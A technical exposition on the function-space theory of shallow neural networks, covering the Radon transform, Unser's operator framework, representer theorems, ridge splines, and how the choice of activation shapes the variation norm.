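In the plane, the Laplacian of the neuron (x₁ − b₀)₊ is one unit of mass per unit of length along the vertical line x₁ = b₀. Any line that is not vertical crosses this line exactly once. If the normal of the crossing line makes an angle θ with the x₁-axis, the integral along it is 1/|sin θ|, whatever its offset b. So the Radon transform is constant in b in every direction except the horizontal one. The filter K removes these constants because it multiplies frequency zero by zero, which leaves only a contribution from the direction (1, 0) at the offset b₀.

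We can find the size of this contribution by backprojection. If g is a unit mass at a single pair (w₀, b₀), then by definition R*g = δ(w₀·x − b₀), the impulse on the hyperplane w₀·x = b₀. For even measures, KR inverts R*, so the filtered Radon transform of this impulse is a unit mass split equally between (w₀, b₀) and (−w₀, −b₀).

Unser illustrates the concentration in the plane with a Gaussian blob that has width ε in one direction and length 1/ε in the other. As ε shrinks, the blob looks more like a line. We can compute how much each direction contributes to the reconstructed height at the blob's centre. For a round blob (ε = 1), all directions contribute equally, so directions within 5 degrees of the short axis contribute about 6% of the height. For ε = 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their share rises to 21%, 61% and 89%.

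A ridge function r(w₀·x) is a superposition of the parallel hyperplanes w₀·x = b with weights r(b). Its filtered Radon transform is therefore zero in every direction except ±w₀, and along w₀ it reproduces the profile r. The transform suits neural networks because tomography and networks both build functions from pieces that vary in only one direction. *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* traces the term "ridge function" to a 1975 paper on tomography by Logan and Shepp.

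### From a function back to its neurons

Let L be a linear operator that acts the same way at every point and in every direction. It multiplies a function's Fourier transform at each frequency ω by a number L̂(|ω|) that depends only on the size of ω. The frequencies of a ridge function with direction w all lie on the line through the origin in that direction, so L changes only the profile r, acting on it as the one-dimensional operator with the same multiplier L̂.

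This lets us match an operator to an activation. L turns σ(w·x − b) into δ(w·x − b) if it turns σ(t) into δ(t), and since the Fourier transform of an impulse is 1 at every frequency, this requires L̂σ̂ = 1. Hence

σ = the inverse Fourier transform of 1/L̂.

The activation σ is then a Green's function of L. *On the Functional Optimality of Neural Networks* (Unser, 2023) describes the correspondence between operators and activations as one-to-one. If L has a null space, the correspondence is one-to-one only up to functions that L sends to zero, because adding one of them to σ does not change Lσ.

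Now apply L to a network of any width, f(x) = ∫ σ(w·x − b) dμ(w, b). Each neuron becomes an impulse on its hyperplane, so Lf = R*μ. The filtered Radon transform then removes the backprojection. The complete operator is

L_R = KRL,

and for an even measure μ, L_R f = μ. It recovers the neurons and their output weights from the function alone.

*Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* shows the steps for a two-dimensional ReLU network with seven neurons. The graph of the network is a surface of flat pieces joined along seven straight creases. Applying the Laplacian leaves only the creases, as seven lines in the plane. The filtered Radon transform then turns each line into a dot in a diagram with the line's angle on one axis and its offset on the other.

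If μ is not even, backprojection adds the mass at (−w, −b) to the mass at (w, b), and L_R returns the even part of μ, which splits the combined mass equally between the two points. This splitting cannot increase the total variation, so the total variation of L_R f, written ‖L_R f‖_M, is the smallest total variation of any measure that produces f, up to functions that L sends to zero. This is the variation norm, now computed from f without a search over networks. For a finite network whose neurons have distinct hyperplanes, it equals Σ|a_k|, so output weights of 1, 2 and −3 give a norm of 6.

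Neurons that share a hyperplane can reinforce or cancel each other. The function |x₁| = (x₁)₊ + (−x₁)₊ has seminorm 2. The seminorm of x₁ = (x₁)₊ − (−x₁)₊ is 0 because the masses 1 and −1 sit at opposite points, so their even part is zero.

### Working out the ReLU

Let L̂ = ω², the multiplier of −Δ. The inverse Fourier transform of 1/ω² is −|t|/2. The slope of |t|/2 jumps from −1/2 to 1/2 at zero, so the second derivative of |t|/2 is δ. Applying −d²/dt² to −|t|/2 therefore also gives δ, as required. The operator Δ, with multiplier −ω², gives |t|/2 instead. The sign does not affect the total variation.

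The construction therefore produces the absolute value, not the ReLU. But (t)₊ = |t|/2 + t/2, so for any network,

Σ a_k |w_k·x − b_k|/2 = Σ a_k (w_k·x − b_k)₊ − ½ Σ a_k (w_k·x − b_k),

and the last sum is an affine function, a linear function plus a constant. The Laplacian of an affine function is zero, so the penalty ignores it. A ReLU network with a free affine term can thus express everything that a network of absolute values with a free affine term can, at the same cost.

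(In the preprint of *From Kernel Methods to Neural Networks*, Unser gives the activation for the operator (−Δ)^(γ/2) as a multiple of |t|^(γ−1), and then sets γ = 1 for the ReLU. The formula requires γ = 2, since γ = 1 would make the activation constant.)

In one dimension, the construction recovers ∫ |f″|. The direction w can only be 1 or −1, and a hyperplane is a single point, so (Rf)(w, b) = f(wb). The factor |ω|^(d−1) is 1 and c₁ = 1/2, so the filter halves the function. L_R f is therefore ½f″(b) for w = 1 and ½f″(−b) for w = −1. Each contributes ½∫ |f″| to the total variation.

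In three dimensions, the filter contributes a factor ω²/(8π²), and together with the Laplacian it amounts to a fourth derivative in b:

L_R f = −(1/8π²) ∂⁴(Rf)/∂b⁴.

For the Gaussian bump f(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/2) in three dimensions, Rf equals 2π exp(−b²/2) in every direction, and the total variation of L_R f is about 7.0. In one dimension, the same formula gives ∫ |f″| ≈ 2.4. The order of the derivative grows with the dimension because the combined multiplier in d dimensions is c_d |ω|^(d+1).

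### Which operators are admissible

Not every L leads to a well-posed problem. Unser calls an operator with a null space admissible if it satisfies three conditions:

1. L̂(ω) is zero only at ω = 0, where it vanishes like |ω|^γ₀ for some γ₀ > 0.
2. At high frequencies, L̂ grows at least as fast as |ω|^γ₁ for some γ₁ > 1.
3. Applying L to a smooth, rapidly decaying function gives a function that decays fast enough to have a finite integral against the polynomials in the null space.

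The order γ₀ of the zero determines the null space, which consists of all polynomials of degree at most n₀, the largest integer strictly less than γ₀. The Fourier transform of a polynomial is supported only at frequency zero, so an operator whose multiplier vanishes to high enough order there sends the polynomial to zero. For the ReLU, γ₀ = 2 and n₀ = 1, so the null space consists of the affine functions. If L̂ has no zero, as with 1 + ω² and its activation e^(−|t|)/2, the null space contains only the zero function.

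A zero at any other frequency would make the null space infinite-dimensional when d is at least 2. In one dimension, such a zero adds only two functions to the null space, a sine and a cosine with the same period, as in Heckman's penalty for the melanoma data. But in two or more dimensions, an operator that treats all directions alike would leave waves of that period unpenalized in every direction, and there are infinitely many directions.

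The second condition makes 1/L̂ integrable at high frequencies, so the activation is continuous. The step function fails this condition because its multiplier grows only like |ω|. Continuity matters for fitting data because a data point could lie exactly on a jump, where the value f(x_i) would not depend continuously on f.

In several dimensions, even the Laplacian sends infinitely many non-affine functions to zero, such as x₁² − x₂². Unser therefore also restricts the function space to functions that grow no faster than a polynomial of degree n₀. For the ReLU, this means at most linear growth, which leaves only the affine functions in the null space.

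### Why a skip connection appears

In a network, the free constant is a bias added to the output, and the free linear term is a skip connection from the inputs directly to the output. Unser's framework adds a bias to sigmoid networks, and both a bias and a skip connection to ReLU networks.

The affine term also keeps the output of infinitely wide networks finite. Suppose a one-dimensional ReLU network has neurons (x + k²)₊ with output weights 1/k², for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The total variation is finite (π²/6), but at x = 0 every neuron contributes 1, so the sum is infinite. This happens because neurons with distant kinks can already be large at the origin.

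Unser subtracts an affine function from each neuron. Ignoring a small amount of smoothing, the corrected neuron is

- (w·x − b)₊ when b is positive,
- (b − w·x)₊ when b is negative.

Each corrected neuron differs from the original by at most an affine function and is zero at the origin. It is non-zero at x only if its hyperplane separates x from the origin, and its value there is at most ‖x‖. Any measure μ with finite total variation M therefore gives a finite function with |f(x)| ≤ M‖x‖, apart from the smoothing and the free affine term. In the example, the neurons become (−k² − x)₊, and their sum is zero for all x ≥ −1.

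The correction also serves the same purpose as the factor β(ξ) that Bartolucci and colleagues used. For a fixed input x, the corrected neuron is zero when |b| exceeds ‖x‖, which ensures that a smallest solution exists. The smoothing removes a jump at b = 0, where the correction switches from one side of the hyperplane to the other.

Unlike the penalty with β, Unser's penalty is the same for every threshold. Shifting or rotating the data leaves the penalty unchanged, and replacing f(x) with f(sx) for a positive s multiplies it by s. Rescaling the inputs therefore only requires rescaling the regularisation parameter λ.

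### One fitting problem, three kinds of norm

With the operator in place, Unser considers the problem

minimise Σ E(y_i, f(x_i)) + ψ(‖L_R f‖),

where E is a convex loss and ψ is a convex, increasing function, such as a multiple of the norm or of its square. The data points must determine the free polynomial, which for the ReLU means that they do not all lie on one hyperplane. Since L_R f is a function or measure on the space of neurons, we can measure it in several ways. The choice of norm determines whether the solution is a kernel method or a neural network.

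**The squared norm.** Suppose the norm is the ordinary L² norm, √(∫∫ |L_R f|² db dw), and ψ is its square. The solution is unique and has the form

f(x) = p₀(x) + Σ c_i ρ(x − x_i),

where p₀ is a polynomial from the null space and ρ is a radial basis function, a function that depends only on the distance ‖x − x_i‖. There is one such function for each data point, as in the classical representer theorem. The Fourier transform of ρ is proportional to 1/(L̂² |ω|^(d−1)). For the ReLU this is 1/|ω|^(d+3), and ρ is a multiple of ‖x‖³ in every dimension. With one input, the solution is the cubic smoothing spline. The penalty |ω|^(d+3) is the one that Sahs and colleagues found for frozen ReLU neurons with uniform coverage, so this case recovers their Hilbert space.

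The null space is much smaller than in the textbook version of this method. In nine dimensions, the standard penalty that leads to ‖x‖³ involves sixth derivatives and leaves all polynomials of degree up to 5 unpenalized. These have 2,002 coefficients, so the problem needs at least that many data points. Unser's version leaves only the affine functions unpenalized, which have 10 coefficients. Unser makes the same comparison for ‖x‖, where his version leaves only the constants unpenalized in any dimension.

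**Norms between the two extremes.** For an Lᵖ norm with p between 1 and 2 and a strictly convex ψ, the solution is still unique and N coefficients c_i still determine it, together with the free polynomial. But f no longer depends linearly on them. To construct it, we first form

g(w, b) = Σ c_i ν_i(w, b),

where ν_i(w, b) is the output of the corrected neuron (w, b) at the data point x_i. Then we raise |g| to the power q − 1, where q = p/(p − 1), and keep the sign of g. Up to a constant factor, the result is the density of output weights in an infinitely wide network, which gives f after we add the polynomial.

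For p = 2, the power is 1, and this network is the sum of radial functions from before. For p = 1.5, the power is 2, so a neuron at which |g| is half its maximum has a quarter of the largest output weight. For p = 1.1, the power is 10, and the same neuron has about a thousandth. As p approaches 1, nearly all the mass is at the neurons where |g| is largest.

**Total variation.** With the norm ‖L_R f‖_M, the problem usually has many solutions. The set of solutions is the closed convex hull of its extreme points, and each extreme point is a finite network

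f(x) = p₀(x) + Σ a_k σ(w_k·x − b_k), with ‖w_k‖ = 1,

that has at most N − dim(null space) neurons. All solutions have the same cost, Σ|a_k|. For the ReLU with d inputs, the null space has dimension d + 1, so 500 examples with ten inputs need at most 489 neurons.

For the four data points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), N = 4 and the null space has dimension 2, so extreme points have at most two kinks. The fits (x − 1)₊ + (x − 2)₊ and 2(x − 1.5)₊ are both extreme points. So is the fit with kinks at 1.25 and 2, where the slope changes by 4/3 and 2/3. The fit with a quadratic piece between 1 and 2 is not an extreme point, but it is a limit of averages of extreme points. Extreme points can therefore use different numbers of neurons, and N − dim(null space) is only an upper limit. In one dimension, the method of Debarre and colleagues finds the sparsest of them. Unser noted in 2023 that nobody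 yet knew whether the method generalises to several inputs.

The theorem requires hidden weights of length 1. For the ReLU and other power functions this is harmless, because we can move the length of w_k into a_k. In a sigmoid network, the length of w_k controls how steeply the neuron rises, and changing the output weight can't make up for fixing it. The theorem therefore describes networks whose sigmoids all have the same steepness, a constraint people don't normally impose in training.

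The construction needs one more change to cover sigmoids. L̂ is real and symmetric in ω, so the inverse Fourier transform of its reciprocal is also symmetric, as |t|/2 is, and cannot rise from one constant to another. Unser therefore adds a Hilbert transform to the filter K, shifting the phase of every frequency by 90 degrees without changing its amplitude. The same theorem then holds for antisymmetric activations, such as a sigmoid centred at zero. The radial basis functions for the squared norm stay the same, because the Hilbert norm does not depend on the phase of σ̂.

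Unser proves that for every admissible L, the function spaces contain all smooth functions that decay rapidly together with their derivatives. Superpositions of neurons plus a polynomial can therefore approximate any continuous function that tends to zero at infinity. Classical approximation theorems for neural networks usually restrict the inputs to a bounded region. Unser doesn't need this restriction because the polynomial balances the growth of the individual neurons.

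### The R-norm and ridge splines

The ReLU case came before the general theory. In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie and colleagues introduced the operator KRΔ and the R-norm, which is the total variation of KRΔf. They started from an infinitely wide network whose neurons have a smooth density, observed that the network's Laplacian is the backprojection of that density, and inverted the relation. For a smooth function f that decays quickly, the R-norm is the total variation of a derivative of Rf of order d + 1 (a fractional derivative when d is even).

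This formula fails for the finite ReLU networks people use. They are not smooth, and they generally grow without bound, so their integrals over hyperplanes are infinite. Ongie and colleagues therefore define the R-norm by duality. They move the operator from f onto a smooth, even test function ψ(w, b) with |ψ| ≤ 1, integrate the result against f, and take the supremum over all such ψ. Despite its name, the R-norm is a seminorm, because it is zero for affine functions.

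If a function has a finite R-norm, an infinitely wide ReLU network represents it exactly on all of d-dimensional space. *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts this with results that give only approximations by finite networks or hold only on a bounded domain. It also develops tools for functions on bounded open sets.

Ongie and colleagues asked which functions a network with bounded weights can represent. Parhi and Nowak turned to fitting data. In *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, they replaced the Laplacian with a derivative of any order m ≥ 2 in the offset b:

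‖f‖_(m) = ‖∂_b^m KRf‖_M.

The matching activation is (t)₊^(m−1)/(m − 1)!, and polynomials of degree below m are unpenalized. Parhi and Nowak call the solutions ridge splines. Setting m = 2 gives the ReLU and the R-norm, and m = 4 gives cubic neurons. In one dimension, ridge splines are ordinary polynomial splines.

Parhi and Nowak proved that at least one smallest solution is a network with at most N − dim(null space) neurons. Earlier proofs of such results assumed that the neurons' parameters come from a closed and bounded set, and some assumed that a solution exists. Here the offsets b range over the whole real line, so they had to prove existence another way, by building a Banach space on which the operator has a stable inverse.

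They also worked out the penalty on the weights that corresponds to each seminorm. Scaling w by a factor s > 0, along with b, multiplies the output of a neuron of order m by s^(m−1), so the cost of the neuron is |a_k|‖w_k‖^(m−1). Training with the penalty

½ Σ (a_k² + ‖w_k‖^(2m−2))

gives the same solutions. For m = 2 this is ordinary weight decay. For cubic neurons the matching penalty contains ‖w_k‖⁶, so ordinary weight decay does not minimise the cubic ridge spline seminorm.

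Unser found gaps in the mathematics of both approaches. Backprojection sends many objects to zero, including every odd measure, such as a mass of 1 at (w, b) with a mass of −1 at (−w, −b). It is therefore invertible only on a suitable space, and the earlier work had not determined in general which spaces qualify. Parhi and Nowak also used a theory that treats functions that differ by a polynomial as the same. This theory does not distinguish (x − b)₊ from |x − b|/2, yet several of their lemmas assume one definite function. Unser calls these derivations flawed but considers the main results correct apart from technical details. The affine correction for each neuron repairs the derivations.

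For the ReLU, Unser describes the new theorem as a refinement of this earlier work. Its main advance is to describe the whole set of solutions. Parhi and Nowak had proved that this set contains a sparse network. The later general theory allowed any admissible operator in place of integer-order derivatives, which brought in activations such as the sigmoid and fractional powers of |t|. It also placed radial basis functions and neural networks in one family of problems, which share the operator L_R and differ only in the norm applied to its output.

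## What changes with the activation

In Unser's construction, the multiplier L̂ is one divided by the activation's Fourier transform. Each activation therefore has its own penalty and its own set of unpenalised functions. The table lists the main cases and leaves out constant factors and signs.

| Activation | Symmetry | L̂(ω) | Null space | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed bump e^(−\|t\|) | even | 1 + ω² | none | slope jumps at 0 |
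| Gaussian bump e^(−t²/2) | even | e^(ω²/2) | none | infinitely smooth |
| \|t\|, and so the ReLU | even | ω² | affine functions | slope jumps at 0 |
| (t)₊^p, p = 2, 3, … | even if p is odd, odd if p is even (apart from a polynomial) | \|ω\|^(p+1) | polynomials of degree at most p | p-th derivative jumps at 0 |
| \|t\|^α, α not a whole number | even | \|ω\|^(α+1) | polynomials of degree at most α, rounded up | derivatives of order below α are continuous |
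| tanh(t/2), and so the sigmoid | odd | sinh(π\|ω\|)/π | constants | infinitely smooth |
| arctan(t) | odd | \|ω\|e^\|ω\| | constants | infinitely smooth |

The growth of L̂ at high frequencies determines how smooth a neuron is. If L̂ grows like |ω|^γ, the activation's derivatives of order below γ − 1 are continuous. The null space can also become large. With ten inputs, it has 11 free coefficients for a ReLU network and 286 for a network of cubic neurons (t)₊³, which needs at least 286 data points.

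Unser includes tanh and arctan, but they don't satisfy all of his conditions. One condition requires L to turn every smooth, rapidly decaying function into a function that also decays. For tanh, L̂ grows exponentially, so L is not defined for many such functions. Without this condition, the function space is not guaranteed to contain all smooth, rapidly decaying functions, and for tanh it doesn't. A tanh neuron with ‖w‖ = 1 is analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point, and so is any combination of such neurons with finite total variation. The space therefore excludes any smooth bump that is exactly zero outside a ball, because such a bump is not analytic. It does contain smooth, decaying functions with no frequencies above some cutoff, and these are enough to approximate any continuous function that tends to zero at infinity.

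### Even and odd activations

The basic construction can only produce even activations because the filtered Radon transform returns an even measure, with equal mass at (w, b) and (−w, −b). If σ is odd, as tanh is, then σ(−w·x + b) = −σ(w·x − b), so the two masses cancel and every even measure over the neurons gives the zero function.

Odd activations need odd measures, which have opposite masses at (w, b) and (−w, −b). Unser obtains these measures by adding a Hilbert transform to the filter K. The transform turns cos t into sin t and 1/(1 + t²) into t/(1 + t²). Applied along b, it turns an even function of (w, b) into an odd one. The new, odd activation is the Hilbert transform of the even activation.

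Each multiplier therefore has an even and an odd activation, which for ω² are |t| and t log|t|. The two activations give the same Hilbert space when the neurons are frozen and uniformly spread, but different spaces when the neurons are learned. The spaces differ because every function with a finite ReLU seminorm has bounded slopes, while the slope of t log|t| is log|t| + 1, which is unbounded near zero.

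Most activations are neither even nor odd, but any σ is the sum of an even part, (σ(t) + σ(−t))/2, and an odd part, (σ(t) − σ(−t))/2. The construction covers σ if one of these parts is a polynomial in the null space, because the free polynomial can then absorb it. For the ReLU, the polynomial part is the odd part, t/2, and for the sigmoid it is the even part, the constant ½.

### Checking GELU, Swish and sine

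GELU is tΦ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Its odd part is t/2. Its second derivative is (2 − t²)e^(−t²/2)/√(2π), which has the Fourier transform (1 + ω²)e^(−ω²/2). Differentiating twice multiplies a transform by −ω², so up to sign

L̂ = ω² e^(ω²/2)/(1 + ω²).

Swish, also called SiLU, is t/(1 + e^(−t)). Its odd part is t/2, like GELU's, and the same method gives L̂ = sinh²(πω)/(π² cosh(πω)). The multipliers for GELU and Swish are zero only at ω = 0, where they behave like ω², and they grow faster than any power of ω. Both activations therefore meet the conditions on zeros and growth, and affine functions are unpenalized, as for the ReLU. Both fail the decay condition for the same reason as tanh.

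At low frequencies, GELU's penalty is almost the same as ReLU's. Its multiplier is 0.5% smaller than ω² at ω = 0.1, but nine times ω² at ω = 3 and about 10,000 times ω² at ω = 5. These figures assume hidden weights of length 1. Ordinary training lets the weights grow, which makes the neurons sharper and lowers the penalty on high frequencies.

This analysis does not apply to the sine. Its Fourier transform is zero except for impulses at ω = ±1, so 1/σ̂ does not exist. With ‖w‖ = 1, every sine neuron satisfies Δf = −f, and so does a sum of any number of them. Sine networks can approximate general functions only because their hidden weights can have any length.

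Unser's operator doesn't give a formula for the norm with ELU, because ELU lacks the required symmetry. Its second derivative is e^t for negative t and zero for positive t, so neither its even nor its odd part is a polynomial. A solution with at most N neurons still exists under the conditions of Bartolucci and colleagues, because that result doesn't depend on symmetry.

### Which spaces contain which

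Heeringa, Spek and colleagues (2023), in *Embeddings between Barron spaces with higher order activation functions*, compare the spaces of two activations by rewriting one network as another. Suppose φ is a combination of scaled and shifted copies of ψ:

φ(t) = ∫ ψ(ut + v) dγ(u, v).

Then we can replace every φ neuron with the corresponding ψ neurons, possibly infinitely many, without changing the function. The inputs lie between −1 and 1 in every coordinate, and a neuron with output weight a adds |a|(1 + ‖w‖₁ + |b|) to the norm. For activations with bounded slopes, the replacement multiplies the norm by at most

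C = ∫ (1 + |u| + |v|) d|γ|(u, v).

If C is finite, the space of φ lies inside the space of ψ.

The same idea orders the powers of the ReLU. For t up to some limit c,

(t)₊² = 2 ∫₀^c (t − u)₊ du,

so a squared ReLU neuron is an average of ReLU neurons with different thresholds. For (t)₊^p the norm weights each neuron by (‖w‖₁ + |b|)^p, and the ReLU norm of a function is then at most three times its squared-ReLU norm. The spaces of the step function, the ReLU, the squared ReLU and the cubic ReLU form a chain in which each contains the next. The inclusions are strict. A ReLU neuron, for example, is not in the space of the squared ReLU, because all functions there have continuous slopes. On an unbounded domain the chain breaks, since (t)₊² grows faster than any function in the ReLU's space.

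Taylor's formula relates smooth activations to the ReLU:

φ(t) = φ(0) + φ′(0)t + ∫₀^t φ″(u)(t − u) du.

The integral is a combination of ReLU neurons with kinks at the points u and weights φ″(u). Heeringa and colleagues prove that if φ has a continuous slope and |φ″| has a finite integral, the ReLU's space contains every function in φ's space. This covers tanh, the sigmoid, GELU and Swish. For tanh, their bound implies that a function's ReLU norm is at most six times its tanh norm. On a bounded domain, replacing the ReLU with one of these activations therefore adds no functions to the space and removes every function with a kink.

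For the sine, the integral of |φ″| is infinite and the inclusion fails. The function sin(100x) has a sine norm of at most 101, but its ReLU norm is at least about 12,800, the total change in its slope between −1 and 1. Weighting high frequencies more strongly gives a sufficient condition for membership. Heeringa and colleagues prove that f belongs to the space of (t)₊^p if some extension of f beyond the domain has a finite integral ∫ (1 + ‖ω‖₁)^(p+1) |f̂(ω)| dω.

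They also state that the tanh space lies inside the arctan space, because dividing the two Fourier transforms gives a kernel that turns arctan into tanh by convolution. This kernel's tails fall only like 1/z², so C is infinite and the argument fails. The inclusion is still true, because 2 arctan(t) − arctan(t/2) approaches its limits much faster than arctan does, and the kernel that turns it into tanh has a finite C.

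### Singular activations without free polynomials

The Fourier transform of the ReLU behaves like −1/ω² near zero, which has an infinite integral over low frequencies. Unser's affine correction of each neuron handles this singularity. Dus (2026), in *Linear Inversion and Radon Measure Representations for Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, instead restricts the target functions. He multiplies σ̂ by (iω)^α, which amounts to differentiating the activation α times. Differentiating the ReLU twice gives a unit impulse, whose transform is 1 at every frequency. The target f must decay fast enough that ∫ (1 + ‖x‖)^p |f(x)| dx is finite for a suitable p. Zero is the only polynomial that satisfies this condition, so the theory needs no free polynomial. For the ReLU, the result requires at least three inputs.

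Dus then uses an explicit frequency filter to obtain a measure over neurons that produces f, with no search over networks. If the differentiated activation is even, this measure depends linearly on f and has the smallest norm among the measures he allows. The evenness condition holds for the ReLU, the leaky ReLU, the absolute value, the step function and B-splines, which are bumps made of polynomial pieces. It is the same condition as in Unser's construction, because it holds exactly when the even or the odd part of σ is a polynomial of degree below α. For the ELU, the measure still produces f, but Dus doesn't prove that its norm is minimal.

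His restrictions exclude the networks people train. He allows only measures that have a density over directions, but a finite network has only finitely many directions. He also requires target functions to decay, which rules out a single ReLU neuron.

### Activations of several variables

A neuron can also apply its activation to several weighted sums at once. *Function-Space Optimality of Neural Architectures with Multivariate Nonlinearities* (Parhi and Unser, 2025) studies neurons of the form ρ(Ax − t), where A is a matrix with m perpendicular rows of length 1, t is a list of m thresholds, and ρ is a function of m variables. Such a neuron varies in m directions and is constant along planes of dimension k = d − m.

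The k-plane transform maps a function to its integrals over all planes of dimension k. For k = d − 1 it is the Radon transform. For k = 1 and d = 3 it integrates along lines. For k = 0 the planes are single points, so the transform is the function itself. The rest of the construction stays the same, except that the filter uses |ω|^k instead of |ω|^(d−1). The activation is the inverse Fourier transform, in m variables, of 1/L̂(‖ω‖). The result about sparse solutions also holds, with the same limit on the number of neurons.

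For the neurons to be continuous, L̂ must grow faster than |ω|^m, so the Laplacian only works for m = 1. The multiplier |ω|^(m+1) gives the activation ‖u‖, the length of u = Ax − t. This activation is the absolute value for m = 1 and the distance from a point for m = d. For m between 1 and d, a neuron's output is the distance from a line or plane.

For example, the distance from the origin in the plane, √(x₁² + x₂²), is a single neuron of this kind with m = 2. To represent it exactly, a ReLU network needs infinitely many neurons, spread evenly over all directions, and has a seminorm of π. The same holds in ten dimensions for the distance from the set where x₁ = x₂ = 0. But the space of unpenalised polynomials also grows with m. With ten inputs and the multiplier |ω|^(m+1), these polynomials have 11 coefficients for m = 1, 66 for m = 2 and 184,756 for m = 10.

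The theory of Parhi and Unser requires L to treat all directions alike, so ρ(u) can depend only on the length of u, apart from an added polynomial. This excludes activations such as max(0, u₁, u₂).

### Learning the activation

Instead of choosing an activation, one can train it along with the weights. Unser (2018), in *A representer theorem for deep neural networks*, gives every neuron its own activation and adds the penalty λ ∫ |σ″(t)| dt for each, with all weight vectors scaled to length 1. The network can have any number of layers. If the training problem has a solution, it has one in which every activation is a linear spline with at most N − 2 kinks:

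σ(t) = b₁ + b₂t + Σ a_k (t − τ_k)₊.

Each neuron in a solution receives N inputs, one from each training example. With the rest of the network fixed, the loss depends on the neuron's activation σ only through its values at these inputs. Elsewhere, σ affects only its own penalty, so it must have the smallest ∫ |σ″| among all functions with the same N values. Linear splines solve this one-dimensional problem. The argument also applies to local minima.

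Unser chose this penalty for two reasons. First, it is zero for linear activations, so a layer that needs no nonlinearity can become linear and merge with the next. The penalty ∫ σ′² also leads to piecewise linear functions, but it is infinite even for σ(t) = t. Second, compositions of piecewise linear functions remain piecewise linear. A penalty on a higher derivative can give cubic splines, and composing three of them gives piecewise polynomials of degree up to 27.

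According to *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn* (2021), the function space of ReLU networks with one input consists of the functions for which this penalty is finite. Learning the activation therefore adds no functions for shallow networks with any number of inputs. A neuron σ(w·x) with ‖w‖ = 1 is an affine function plus a combination of ReLU neurons in the same direction, and the absolute values of their output weights add up to ∫ |σ″|. Conversely, a ReLU neuron is a learned activation with penalty 1. If the affine term is not penalized, both kinds of network have the same function space and the same seminorm. The advantage of learning the activation is that one neuron with ten kinks can replace ten ReLU neurons.

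For deeper networks, Unser cites 2015 experiments by Agostinelli and colleagues, who used learned activations made of a fixed number of ReLUs. These gave lower classification error than ordinary ReLU networks on two image datasets, with relative reductions of 9.4% on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% on CIFAR-100. Agostinelli and colleagues penalised the squares of the coefficients, so their experiments support learned piecewise linear activations but do not test Unser's penalty.

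Unser's group now uses learned activations to reconstruct medical images. Some reconstruction methods alternate between fitting the scanner's measurements and applying a trained denoising network. Guaranteeing that this process converges usually requires a denoiser that never increases the distance between any two images, which limits what it can do. In *Neuronal Architectures with Trainable Activations for Stable Medical Image Reconstruction* (2025), Unser proposes learning the activations while limiting their slopes. If all slopes lie between −1 and 1 and no weight matrix increases distances, the network doesn't either. In *Deep-Spline Neural Networks for Stable Image Reconstruction* (2026), he reports competitive and robust results on denoising and reconstruction.

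### Bumps with learned widths

For radial bumps, the choice of function matters much less once the network also learns their widths. Shao, Pieper and Tian (2026), in *Sparse RBF Networks for PDEs and Nonlocal Equations*, study networks of the form

f(x) = Σ c_k r_k^(s−d) φ(‖x − z_k‖/r_k),

where training chooses the centres z_k and the widths r_k, up to a maximum width, and the penalty is Σ|c_k|. They prove that on a bounded domain with a reasonably regular boundary, the function space is the Besov space B^s_(1,1), which contains, roughly, the functions whose derivatives up to order s are integrable. The result holds for Gaussians and for three other common families (Matérn, inverse multiquadric and Wendland functions), as long as φ is itself smooth enough to belong to the space.

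The factor r^(s−d) determines the space because it sets how much narrow bumps add to the norm. A bump of height 1 and width r adds about r^(d−s). With d = 2 and s = 4, halving the width multiplies this amount by 4, whatever the bump's shape. Narrow bumps provide the high frequencies that a single wide bump lacks. In a kernel method with one fixed width, the shape has a much larger effect, because the Gaussian's Hilbert space contains only very smooth functions while the Matérn kernels give Sobolev spaces. Unser's construction likewise fixes the steepness of a tanh neuron by setting ‖w‖ = 1, so the exact shape of the activation affects the space.

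The norms for different bumps agree only up to constant factors, so the choice of bump can still affect results on finite data. When Shao and colleagues used these networks to solve differential equations, the bump families gave similar approximations, but Gaussians were consistently the most accurate and robust. Removing the factor r^(s−d) made the results noticeably worse on a two-dimensional test problem whose solution has two localised bumps.

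## Which functions are cheap and which are costly

The ReLU seminorm of a function is the smallest total output weight with which a shallow network of any width can represent it, when hidden weights have length 1 and the affine part is not counted. For a function of one input, the seminorm is ∫ |f″|. With several inputs, it depends strongly on whether the function varies along a few directions or along all of them.

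### Ridges, sums and products

A ridge function r(w·x) with ‖w‖ = 1 has norm ∫ |r″(t)| dt for any number of inputs, because its filtered Radon transform is zero except in the directions ±w. A single neuron has norm 1 whether it has two inputs or two thousand. A ridge with a triangular cross-section of height 1 and width 2 has norm 4, the same as the triangle has as a function of one variable.

Ridge functions in different directions cannot cancel one another, so their costs add up. For example, |x₁| + … + |x_d| costs 2d. Products of two inputs are also cheap. On the unit ball,

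x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²,

and the profiles t²/2 and −t²/2 have second derivatives of size 1 on an interval of length 2. The product therefore costs at most 4 on the ball, in any dimension. (The cost on a domain is the smallest cost of any function that agrees with f there.)

Even a function that varies in every direction can have a small norm. The distance from the origin, ‖x‖, is the average of |w·x| over all directions w, divided by the average of |w₁|. Each |w·x| has norm 2, and all the weights in the average are positive, so nothing cancels and the distance function has norm 2 divided by the average of |w₁|. This is 4 in three dimensions, about 13.6 in 30 dimensions, and roughly √(2πd) for large d.

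### Bumps must become smoother as the dimension grows

Let f be (1 − ‖x‖²)^k inside the unit ball and zero outside. A hyperplane at distance |b| < 1 from the centre cuts the ball in a smaller ball of radius √(1 − b²) and dimension d − 1, so

(Rf)(w, b) = C (1 − b²)^p, with p = k + (d − 1)/2

and a constant C. In odd dimensions, the seminorm takes d + 1 derivatives of this function in b and integrates the absolute value. Near b = 1 the function vanishes like (1 − b)^p. If p = d, derivative number d has a jump there and the next one has an impulse, which still has finite mass. For smaller p the total variation is infinite. The cost is therefore finite exactly when k ≥ (d + 1)/2, as *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* proves for odd d from 3 upwards. This requires k ≥ 2 in three dimensions, k ≥ 6 in eleven and k ≥ 51 in 101.

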